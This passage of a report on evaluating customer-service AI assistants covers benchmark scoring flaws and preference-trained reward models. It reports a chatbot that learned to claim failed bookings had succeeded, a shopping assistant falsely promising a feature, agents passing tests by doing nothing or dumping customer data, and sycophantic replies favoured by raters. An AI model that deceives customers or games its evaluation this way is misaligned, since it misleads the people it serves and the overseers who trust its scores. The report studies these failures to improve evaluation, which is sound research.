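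Errors that took some inference to detect were harder to find. None of the programs found any context errors, and every program missed the same 84 mistakes. Only 8 per cent of those 84 were errors in ordinary numbers, although such errors made up a third of all mistakes. Another 26 involved comparisons, as when a report said that one team had outscored the other in a quarter that ended 28–28. A further 14 were in statements such as "the only other" player to score ten points or more, which can be checked only by looking at every other player. Checking a travel assistant's claim that "This is our only refundable fare" would likewise require looking at every other fare.

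Many wrong names came from sentences for which the networks had no data. The reports usually ended by mentioning the next game, which the data did not include, so the networks guessed the opponent and the day of the week. An assistant makes the same mistake if it promises a delivery date for an order that has none. A checking program should therefore flag values that are missing from the record as well as those that contradict it.

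These programs date from 2021, and current language models can probably find more errors. A refund is also much easier to check than a basketball report, because the record contains one amount and one date.

### PARADISE

Evaluators were already measuring task completion in the 1990s. In 1997, Marilyn Walker and three colleagues introduced PARADISE to evaluate spoken assistants, such as those giving train times. They assumed that user satisfaction depends on whether the assistant completes the task and on how much time and trouble the conversation takes.

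To measure success, an evaluator lists the values that the user and the assistant had to exchange, such as the departure city and time, and checks how many they got right. A statistic called kappa corrects this share for lucky guesses:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that agree with the task, and P(E) is the share that would agree by chance. If an assistant gets 90 per cent of values right and would get 20 per cent right by guessing, κ is 0.875. Correcting for chance makes it fairer to compare a task that has two possible answers with one that has fifty.

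The costs, written cᵢ, can include the number of turns, the time taken and the number of misunderstandings. PARADISE combines them with success in a single score:

performance = α × N(κ) − Σᵢ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

N converts each quantity into standard deviations above or below its average. The weights α and wᵢ come from a regression that predicts users' answers to a satisfaction questionnaire.

Developers could thus measure success separately from speed and see how much each contributed to satisfaction, but users' satisfaction ratings determined the weight given to success. Suppose the regression gives success a weight of 0.3 and the number of turns a weight of 0.4. An assistant that is one standard deviation more successful but takes one standard deviation more turns then scores 0.1 lower. If customers complete the questionnaire right after the chat, those who expect 810 dollars have no reason to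 be less satisfied than those who expect 180, so the regression will give success too small a weight. PARADISE's comparison of values would still detect the wrong amount, so an operator can keep that comparison and replace the satisfaction weights with the actual costs of errors.

### Inform and Success rates

Testing with live users is slow, and most researchers working on MultiWOZ use its stored conversations instead. Each conversation has a goal, such as finding a cheap restaurant in the north of Cambridge and getting its phone number. Nekvinda and Dušek explain that the Inform rate is the share of conversations in which the last venue or train the system offered meets the user's conditions, for every kind of service in the goal. The Success rate is the share in which the system also mentions every detail the user wanted.

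The scoring program reads replies with placeholders instead of values, so it can't look up the restaurant the system named. When it finds a placeholder for a restaurant's name, it searches the database using the conditions the system has recorded so far and picks one of the results. It checks only that a placeholder for the phone number appears. A refund assistant scored this way could pass by writing AMOUNT and DATE, even if the customer saw the wrong amount and date.

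Picking one result makes the score depend partly on luck. Suppose the system overlooks "in the north" and the search returns ten restaurants, three of them in the north. A program that picks one at random will accept the offer in 30 per cent of runs. Some research groups accepted any overlap between the search results and the suitable venues, so this conversation would always pass. Others required every result to be suitable, so it would always fail.

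The rates are of little use for judging bookings, because the database doesn't record which tables or rooms are free. They also don't show how a system handles its own mistakes. The system writes each reply as the next turn of the stored human conversation, so a wrong answer doesn't change what the user says next.

### τ-bench and pass^k

In τ-bench (tau-bench), which Shunyu Yao and three colleagues published in 2024, the assistant conducts a whole conversation with a customer played by a language model that follows written instructions. The assistant, which researchers usually call an agent, receives a policy, a set of tools and the database of a fictional airline or shop.

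Each task comes with a list of correct actions. The scoring program carries them out on a clean copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. For some tasks, it also searches the agent's replies for required text, such as a total. The agent then has to pass both checks, but its tone and wording otherwise don't matter. In a refund task, the target database might contain a payment of 180 dollars, and the required text might be "180". If the agent paid the right amount, it would pass with any reply that included "180" but fail if it told the customer 810 dollars instead.

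Language models can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k trials of the same task. If every trial succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass^k = p^k

Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k trials of a task. If an agent succeeds in 95 per cent of trials, its pass^8 is 0.95⁸, or 0.66. To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The evaluator then divides the number of ways to choose k successes from c by the number of ways to choose k trials from n, and averages the results over all tasks. For a task with nine successes in ten trials, the estimate of pass^2 is 36/45, or 0.8. A more lenient measure, pass@k, requires only one success in k trials.

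Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k values. An agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.66, while one that always succeeds on 95 per cent of the tasks and always fails on the rest has 0.95. Each would fail about 5,000 customers out of 100,000, but if the failures always involve the same requests, the operator can identify those requests and send them to staff.

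Agents often fail at tasks they can complete. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times. They calculated consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Consistency is 1 for a task that a model always completes or always fails, but 0.36 for one it completes four times out of five. Average consistency was low for all the models and improved little over the period, although accuracy rose considerably.

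### False promises and agents that do nothing

A database comparison doesn't detect false statements. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong advice without changing any database entry. In a τ-bench task with the same question, the correct outcome would be an unchanged database, so the wrong advice would pass unless the reply lacked some required text. The text check can't forbid words, only confirm that the required ones are present. If the agent has paid the refund and its reply contains "180", it will pass even if the reply also includes invented promises.

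Some tasks ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct result is an unchanged database. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that did nothing. It passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, which could hold a conversation and look up bookings, had passed 35 per cent of the airline tasks.

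The emphasis on consistency made this worse. An agent that does nothing gets the same result in every trial, so its pass^k score on the airline tasks was 38 per cent for every k, while a working agent's score falls as k rises. Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that printed the entire database, which contained the required text for a few more tasks. It passed 40 per cent of the airline tasks and 9.6 per cent of the retail ones. Training an agent on these results would reward it for doing nothing or for disclosing customers' data indiscriminately.

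### Wrong targets and faulty code

Targets can also be wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 112 runs by the model Kimi-K2.6 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The experts disagreed with the official result in 11 cases. The benchmark had counted eight successes as failures and three failures as successes. Because these errors partly cancelled out, the overall score was only about 4.5 percentage points too low.

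In one flight task, a customer wanted to cancel two bookings and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost in total. The remaining two cost 402 and 306 dollars, and the agent correctly answered 708. It also made all five expected tool calls, but it failed because its reply did not contain "1628", a total that included flights the customer was cancelling. An agent that made the same changes but gave 1628 as the total would have passed.

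In another task, a customer wanted to return two orders, but the agent transferred the customer to a human employee without starting either return. The agent still passed because the target database was unchanged and no other check required the returns.

The scoring code can also be faulty. τ-bench's scoring function builds the target database by resetting the agent's database and carrying out the correct actions, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. The benchmark's own program avoids this error because it records the agent's result before the reset. Anyone who calls the function again after the conversation has ended will compare the target with itself, so even an agent that took no action can pass the database check.

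Others had already reported that the function leaves the database changed. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, measured how much this distorted the scores of 4,320 conversations about retail tasks, and corrected the scores by repeating every recorded tool call on a clean database. The number of conversations that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent.

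| Agent | Original success | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, clearly behind two of the Qwen models. Those two were too close to rank against each other. The fault does not affect scores from τ-bench's own program, but anyone using a different program needs to check for it.

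Even the corrected scores may be too high, because the text check accepts a required number inside a longer one. If a refund task required "180", a reply that promised 1800 dollars would pass that part of the test. Chen's automated tests of the scoring code also failed to detect this problem.

### Wrong charges in agents' logs

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how much harm an agent did. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used language models to search logs of agents' actions and found that agents had charged flights to the wrong credit card. Many benchmarks give such a run a zero, the same score as a run in which the agent declines to act. They also found that an agent supplied with τ-bench had real test tasks among its worked examples, so they discarded its results.

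Logs can contain errors of their own. Chen describes an earlier report that τ-bench's scoring code adds the correct actions to the end of the agent's recorded ones. This had happened in 1,523 of 2,334 airline records in the leaderboard's public archive. In 58 of them, the log contained the full correct sequence although the agent had called no tools. Anyone using such a log to find out what an agent did has to remove the added actions first.

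Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check τ-bench logs for four kinds of violation: making unauthorised changes, using wrong amounts in transactions, skipping identity checks and getting around the policy. They report that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models committed far fewer violations, and serious ones were rare, though these findings depend on how accurately the language model judged the logs.

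Rabanser and colleagues graded violations 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the most serious counted only four times as much as the mildest. As the example with assistants A and B showed, such a narrow range can hide very large differences in consequences. But the researchers kept this safety score out of their overall reliability score so that good average behaviour could not hide rare, serious harm.

### Repairs

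Supporters of outcome checks can rightly reply that these faults are repairable when they lie in the targets or the scoring code. A reader can look at the required text "1628", add up the fares and correct it. There is no way to find where COMET, or a crowd worker who gave a rating of 4, gave too little weight to a wrong digit.

Other researchers have already made many of these corrections. An audit by Alejandro Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. The benchmark has been revised since its release, but when Yano, Hirako and colleagues prepared a Japanese version (*J-tau*, 2026), they still found about a tenth of the airline and retail tasks invalid. They also corrected the flight total to 708 dollars. In several other tasks, the instructions omitted the customer's preferred payment method,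 so an agent could match the target only by luck. Yano and colleagues added it.

On the six repaired airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 27.8 to 77.8 per cent. The repaired tasks were in Japanese and the originals in English, but the change of language is unlikely to explain the rise, because the same model did 9.8 percentage points worse in Japanese on the airline tasks that needed no repairs.

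Yano and colleagues also changed how the benchmark treats empty replies. The original program retried them up to three times and then left the trial out of the score, as if a technical fault had interrupted it. The small model Qwen3.5-4B often returned empty or malformed output. It scored 93.3 per cent on the English airline tasks when those trials were left out, and 28.7 per cent when they counted as failures.

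The remaining faults in the scoring code are simple to fix. The program can restore the database after building the target and match numbers only in full. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues also ask developers to publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Readers can then see that a score of 40 per cent on the original airline tasks shows little ability.

False promises require a further check because the database doesn't record them. In Vaghasiya and colleagues' benchmark, Tool-Veritas, a program checks the required database changes, then a language model judges matters such as compliance with the policy. The language model cannot overrule a failed database check. To catch the invented free order in the running example, the language model would need the shop's policy and a specific question, such as whether the reply promises anything the policy doesn't allow.

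Tool-Veritas results matched expert judgements in 95.5 per cent of 420 runs. In all 19 disagreements, the benchmark failed a run that the experts would have passed. The experts confirmed all 346 passes, but by the calculation used earlier for error-free samples, up to about 0.9 per cent of passes could still be wrong. That limit is optimistic because six models attempted the same 70 tasks, so the runs were not independent.

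Judging was less reliable when a language model made the whole decision. Experts disagreed with 30.5 per cent of the official results on LiveMCPBench, which uses this method. Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran the same model on the benchmark 23 times and got scores between 57.9 and 76.8 per cent. Some of that variation came from the agent, but the judge also wrote new criteria for every run. The tasks differed from those in the other benchmarks, so the size of the gap in reliability is uncertain.

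### Current scores

Recent models do well on the repaired tasks. These are some of the results from Yano and colleagues' Japanese version, averaged over three trials per task. τ²-bench added the telecom tasks, which involve helping customers fix problems with their phones.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3% | 81.6% | 98.2% |
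| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 78.9% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83.3% | 85.1% | 96.2% |

On the English tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.3 per cent for airline, 81.3 per cent for retail and 85.1 per cent for telecom. Qwen3.5-397B scored 86.7, 88.9 and 98.5 per cent. Empty replies counted as failures, and the invalid tasks were still included. Newer versions of some of these models have come out since the tests.

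GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 retail trials in Japanese. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, attributed 23 of these failures to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer and four to the benchmark. By that count, the agent was at fault in 6.7 per cent of the trials. At the same rate, an operator with 100,000 such requests would have about 6,700 failures caused by the agent, but the score doesn't distinguish failures that make customers ask again from those that give them the wrong refund.

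## What reward models learn from preference labels

Developers also use preferences to train reward models, whose scores then guide the assistant's training. If raters tend to choose well-worded replies with the wrong refund amount, the reward model learns to score such replies higher, and training pushes the assistant to produce them.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If replies A and B have rewards rᴬ and rᴮ, then

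P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᴬ − rᴮ)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The Elo ratings of long and short answers used the same curve on a different scale. Because only the difference matters, adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

Training adjusts the rewards until the labels are as probable as possible. For each pair, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual loss, which training tries to reduce:

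loss = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The loss is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the chosen reply leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. If a share p of raters prefers A to B, the average loss is lowest when

rᴬ − rᴮ = ln(p / (1 − p))

The reward model therefore learns the log odds of being preferred. The record affects the result only through the raters' choices.

### When the wrong price gets the higher reward

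Suppose reply A is correct and plain. Reply B thanks the customer, apologises for the wait and gives the amount as 810 dollars instead of 180. A rater notices the error with probability d and then chooses A. A rater who misses it chooses B with probability s, because B is more polished. The probability that a rater prefers A is

d + (1 − d)(1 − s) = 1 − s(1 − d)

The learned reward favours the wrong price when this is below one half, which happens when

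d < 1 − 1/(2s)

If s is 0.7, the threshold is 0.286.

| Raters who notice the error | Raters who prefer the correct reply | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 20% | 44% | −0.24 |
| 28.6% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 51% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 93% | 2.59 |

The threshold is 0.167 if s is 0.6 and 0.375 if s is 0.8. Under these assumptions it can't exceed 0.5, so the reply with the error is never preferred overall if more than half the raters notice the error. Just above the threshold, though, the margin is small. At 30 per cent detection, the correct reply leads by only 0.04, and a slightly warmer greeting in B could reverse that.

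In the model, every rater who notices the error chooses A. If only a share k of them do, the threshold becomes (s − 0.5)/(s + k − 1). With s at 0.7 and k at 0.8, it rises from 0.286 to 0.4. The model also has a detection rate that doesn't depend on wording, although raters catch fewer errors in assertive texts. An average detection rate therefore overstates how often raters catch errors in the most confident replies.

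A real reward model also applies what it learned from other pairs. Suppose it adds a fixed bonus for polish and subtracts a fixed amount for a wrong price. When both replies are correct, the polished one wins 70 per cent of the time (s = 0.7), so the bonus is 0.85. When two replies are equally polished and one is wrong, raters who notice the error choose the correct reply and the rest guess. If 20 per cent notice (d = 0.2), the correct reply wins 60 per cent of the time, so the deduction is 0.41. The polished, wrong reply then leads the plain, correct one by 0.44 instead of 0.24. The deduction exceeds the bonus only if d is above 2s − 1, which is 0.4 here.

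All of this assumes that the reward model can detect a wrong amount. Its input is the conversation and the reply, and if neither contains the record, 180 and 810 are equally plausible. Even if raters catch every error, their labels can't train it to identify the right amount for a new customer.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general version of the result for sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. For example, a refund assistant might agree with a customer who wrongly says, "I think I'm owed 810 dollars." If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, endorsing the belief gets a higher average reward than correcting it whenever the log odds of raters preferring the endorsement are above zero on average across all pairs of endorsing and correcting replies.

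Because the average is of log odds, it can give a different result from a count of wins. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer the false reply in nine pairs out of ten, but 99 per cent prefer the correct one in the tenth. The average log odds of preferring the false reply are then −0.09, so correct replies still receive slightly more reward on average.

Real reward models fit the choices only approximately, and Shapira and colleagues calculate how much error the result can tolerate. If all the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, an average tilt of 0.24 towards false replies is certain to carry over to the reward model only if the model's predicted probabilities are off by about 0.02 or less on average. With a tilt this small and a larger error, a reward model could favour either reply.

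### An error of 5 dollars and an error of 5,000

Even if raters notice every error, preference labels don't record how large each error is. Raters prefer the correct reply to one that is wrong by 5 dollars, and they also prefer it to one that is wrong by 5,000, so both comparisons produce the same label. If raters click the wrong button 2 per cent of the time, the reward difference between the correct and incorrect replies is ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9, in both cases.

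Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can reliably make up for this loss. Their argument applies, for example, to two assistants that differ on only two requests. On one, the first assistant states a refund correctly and the second gets it wrong. On the other, the second writes a better greeting. One operator loses $5,000 from the wrong refund, so it prefers the first assistant. Another loses $5 and cares more about the greeting, so it prefers the second. Both operators' raters record one win for each assistant. A method that uses only these labels must select the same assistant for both operators, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

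Such trade-offs occur in ordinary training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 test examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27 per cent of the examples was higher at the end than at the start. The labels contained no information about which examples could acceptably get worse.

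The Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often raters choose one reply over the other. This partly works, because people waver more between replies of similar quality. If raters miss many 5-dollar errors and few 5,000-dollar ones, replies with the larger error get a lower reward. But the frequency measures how easy the choice was, and an easy choice may have little at stake. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the model would learn almost the same difference in reward for each. Preference datasets also usually contain only one judgement of each pair, which can't show how often raters would choose each reply.

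### Graded preferences and margins

Asking raters how much better a reply is restores some of the lost information. They might choose between "slightly better" and "much better", and the developer can turn each grade into a margin m:

loss = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen + m))

With a margin of 3, the chosen reply has to lead by 3 more points to reach the same loss as it would with no margin. Meta used such margins to train the reward models for Llama 2 in 2023.

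A few grades can't cover the range of costs in customer service. If "much better" is the top grade, raters will give it to the correct reply whether the other reply's error costs 500 dollars or 5,000. Raters who miss an error may also grade the wrong reply "much better" because of its wording, and the margin then trains the reward model to prefer that reply more strongly.

Whitfill and Slocum use money instead of grades. They ask raters how much they would pay to replace one reply with the other, and fit the difference in reward to that amount by minimising the squared error. A minority who notice an error can then outweigh everyone else. In the refund example with 20 per cent detection, suppose those who notice value the correction at 630 dollars and the others value their preferred wording at 1 dollar. The average is

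0.2 × 630 − 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.3) × 1 = 125.68 dollars

in favour of the correct reply, whereas the ordinary labels favoured the wrong one. If no rater has the record, d is 0 and the wrong reply still wins.

The researchers collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five people, who said the extra question made judging take 6 to 10 per cent longer. In one experiment, raters compared pairs of models that differed on only three requests. Training on the amounts favoured the model the rater preferred overall in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for training on plain preferences.

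They then trained a chat model each way and checked how often it favoured the better reply in new pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the pairs by whether the replies differed in substance or style.

| Pairs tested | Trained on plain preferences | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All, weighted by the amount raters would pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
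| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The amounts of money raters said an improvement was worth to them shifted the training from style towards substance, as intended, but the gain on substance was small. The conversations were general chats, and nobody paid any money. For a refund, the operator needs to know the cost to the customer and the firm, which it can often calculate from the record without asking a rater.

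### How selection enlarges a small bias

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. The assistant writes n replies to a request, the reward model scores them, and the system sends the highest-scoring one. Suppose 10 per cent of an assistant's replies are the polished, wrong reply B and the rest are the correct reply A. If B has the higher reward, the system sends it whenever it appears among the n candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

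| Candidates | Wrong replies sent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 16 | 81% |
| 64 | 99.9% |

Selection uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 would have the same effect as a lead of 0.24. In practice rewards also vary with length, tone and other features, which weakens the effect. Suppose the rewards of correct and wrong replies each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong replies average 0.24 higher. The share of wrong replies among those selected then rises from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent with 16 candidates and 17 per cent with 100.

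Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula. Let g be 1 for a wrong reply and 0 for a correct one, and let U be the share of the assistant's replies that score no higher than this one. Selection changes the rate of wrong replies by

n × Cov(g, U^(n−1))

The covariance is positive if wrong replies are more common among the highest scores than elsewhere. It is zero if errors are unrelated to the score, so a reward model that only fails to detect wrong amounts doesn't change how often they occur. The error rate rises only if the reward model gives higher scores to something that tends to accompany the errors. A refund assistant that can't find the amount may admit it or invent a figure, and since raters mark refusals down, selection would favour the invented figure. This is an inference from how people rate general chatbots and needs testing on refund conversations.

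The researchers tested the prediction on trivia and similar questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the wrong answer and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n selection made a language model endorse more wrong answers on these questions and fewer on the others. A reward model can therefore improve accuracy on one kind of request and reduce it on another, and an average over both may hide the change.

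Training the assistant has a similar effect. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original assistant. At the theoretical optimum, a reward lead of Δ multiplies the odds of a reply by e^(βΔ), where β is the reciprocal of the penalty coefficient. Malik and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05 in their training runs, so β was 20. A lead of 0.24 would then multiply the odds by about 120, raising the frequency of a wrong reply from 1 in 1,000 attempts to about 11 per cent. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, and it cannot amplify an error that the assistant never produces.

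### Training towards BLEU and ROUGE

Researchers ran into this problem before reward models became common. In 2016, Yonghui Wu and colleagues at Google reported training a neural translation system on human translations and then training it further to raise a variant of BLEU designed for single sentences. From English to French, the extra training raised BLEU from 40.4 to 41.2, but human ratings went from 4.46 to 4.44 out of 6. Wu and colleagues suggested that BLEU might not match what people value, but also that the BLEU gain was small and that 500 rated sentences might be too few to detect an improvement.

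In a clearer case from 2017, Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher trained a program that summarises news to raise its ROUGE score directly. Its ROUGE score for single words rose from 38.3 to 41.2, but human ratings of readability fell from 6.8 to 4.2 out of 10, partly because summaries tended to end in short, broken-off sentences. When they combined this with ordinary training on human summaries, the program scored 39.9 on ROUGE and 7.0 for readability, so training on an imperfect measure can still help if something else keeps the text readable.

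Neither experiment measured wrong names or numbers. Translations chosen using COMET had more wrong numbers than those chosen using BLEU, which is more direct evidence that optimising a score can increase factual errors.

### Assistants trained on user satisfaction

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest experiment to a refund assistant. A chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. The users, played by a language model, couldn't see the tool's output. They tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error and positive feedback when it said the booking had succeeded. The researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot on this feedback.

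The trained model learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. In other conversations, it tried to talk the user out of the trip or kept asking for details as if the booking had not failed. The original model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, almost never did any of this. Users could not check the claim while they were giving feedback, so d, as defined above, was 0.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in real products. The model was small, the researchers designed the tool to fail, and there were no real customers who could later complain about a missing ticket. The training also used separate approvals and disapprovals instead of a reward model fitted to pairs. Williams and colleagues argue that the training method matters little because the problem is in the feedback, and they got similar results with a different method in preliminary tests.

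*RLHS* (2025) reports the same divergence for an assistant that advises shoppers. During standard training on human feedback, shoppers' satisfaction ratings rose steadily while the real value of the advice to them fell, eventually below zero. In one case, the assistant falsely claimed that a product had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted. A shopper can discover this only after buying the product, and by then the satisfaction rating is already in the training data.

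These two experiments are weak evidence about commercial assistants. Neither trains a reward model on pairs of replies in which one has a wrong price, so the detection threshold is still calculated from stated assumptions.

### How well reward models detect factual errors

There is more evidence on whether reward models can recognise false statements in general. In the factuality part of RewardBench 2, a reward model scores four answers to a question someone asked a chatbot. One answer is accurate and three contain errors, often small ones deep in the text. The model passes if it scores the accurate answer highest, so random guessing would pass 25 per cent of the time. These are some of the results from 2025.

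| Model | Type | Accurate answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, 72 billion parameters | Model judge | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | Reward model | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Model judge | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model judge | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Model judge | 67.4% |

Even the best model in the table put a false answer first about once in eight questions. Newer models may do better.

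Some of the wrong answers were mistakes that language models had made on their own, and others came from models that the researchers had told to insert subtle errors. Natural mistakes alone would have given Malik and colleagues too few questions, so they included 269 questions with planted errors alongside 213 with natural ones. They found that the test was hardest when all the wrong answers were natural mistakes. A developer who tests a reward model only by changing 180 to 810 in good replies may therefore overestimate how many of the assistant's own mistakes it will catch.

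Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five language models of similar size on two collections of preferences. The models trained on the Tulu collection scored 8.5 to 12.9 points higher for factuality than those trained on the Skywork collection, while the Skywork models were much better at recognising answers that stayed on topic. This fits the idea that reward models learn the preferences in their labels, but Tulu was also more than three times as large as Skywork. GPT-4o produced Tulu's labels and also helped decide which answers in the factuality test were accurate, so the test may have favoured models trained on Tulu.

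A reward model's high test score doesn't guarantee that it will produce a better assistant. Across 113 reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-16 selection on seven other tests. Of the benchmark's six parts, factuality was the most closely related to those results. But when the researchers used reward models to train an assistant, models with average scores from about 50 to 69 gave nearly the same result. Several with higher scores did worse because they had started from a different language model than the assistant or learned from different kinds of request.

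### Where the error appears in the reply

A reward model may also miss an error because of where it appears in the answer. For *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) generated answers of eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted false statements into one copy of each answer and similar true statements at the same places in another, so that a reward model could not choose between the copies by length or style. Half of the test used factual errors and half used harmful content.

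Huang and colleagues tested one reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o generally became less accurate as the answers grew longer, although the longer answers also had more false statements inserted into them. It also missed more errors in the middle of an answer than at the beginning or end. The reward model was little affected by length, but it was better at detecting errors near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that this comes from its training, in which the two texts of a pair begin with the same request and differ only later.

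If the pattern holds for customer service, a wrong amount in the first sentence of a reply would lower its reward less than the same error in the last sentence, although customers may be more likely to read the first. The evidence for this is weak because the study tested only two models, both now old, and its shortest answers were many times longer than a refund reply. The study is more relevant to assistants that explain contracts or insurance policies at length.

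### Wrong labels in the tests

Errors in the labels affect these results too. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, which Land helped create. They had 114 models answer the questions and estimated each model's general ability. Stronger models should agree with a correct label more often than weaker ones. If agreement falls as ability rises, the label is probably wrong.

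The method flagged 874 questions, or about 5 per cent of those it could analyse. GPT-5.4, which reviewed the arguments for and against each label, judged 81 per cent of the flagged labels to be wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3 per cent of unflagged labels. In one flagged question, the answer labelled as better states that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. A reward model trained on such a label would learn to reward a false statement, just as it would if a rater missed the wrong refund amount.

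In the factuality part of RewardBench 2, the method flagged 10 per cent of the questions. If all those labels were wrong, a reward model that always ranked the correct answer first would score about 90 per cent, so the best score of 87.2 per cent may be closer to perfect than it looks. A high score can also come from agreeing with the wrong labels. Skywork-Reward-V2, second in the table above, agreed with 78 per cent of the flagged labels in the preference tests, compared with 38 per cent for other reward models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the tests or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but they can't tell which because the training data are not public.

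The highest share of flagged labels, 32 per cent, was in a part of another collection, RM-Bench, that pairs short, correct answers with detailed answers containing planted errors. Land and Bikel think the detailed answers may be better despite their errors because the short ones are so much less useful. That may be reasonable for a general question about history or cooking, but for a refund, "180 dollars, 14 March" is better than a detailed answer that promises 810 dollars. An operator who removed such pairs from its training data as mislabelled would be discarding the labels it most needs.

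## Rewards based on severity, facts and outcomes

A preference label shows which of two replies was preferred, but not how much harm the errors in the rejected reply would have caused. Developers can instead base the reward on how severe each error is, how many statements are true, or whether the assistant completed the task. These all add information that preferences lack, but an assistant can still earn a high reward for a reply that misleads a customer.

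### Severity as a reward for each word

*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) trains translation systems on error marks from XCOMET, which grades each error it finds as minor, major or critical. Every word in a marked passage gets a reward set by the grade, and all other words get the reward for correct text. In the refund reply, a critical mark on "810" would lower the reward for that word only. With a single reward for the whole sentence, the system has to learn from many examples which word was wrong.

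The team compared five conversions while training a system to translate from English to French. Before this training, the system had a COMET score of 86.01.

| Conversion | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| The team's own, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
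| All errors alike | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM weights, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |

Only the first conversion improved the score. Ramos and colleagues think gradual steps between rewards keep training stable. But the first conversion places a critical error 7 points below correct text and a minor error 4 points below, a ratio of 1.75, while the actual costs for assistants A and B differed by a factor of 4,000. The rewards that worked best for training are therefore a poor measure of what errors cost.

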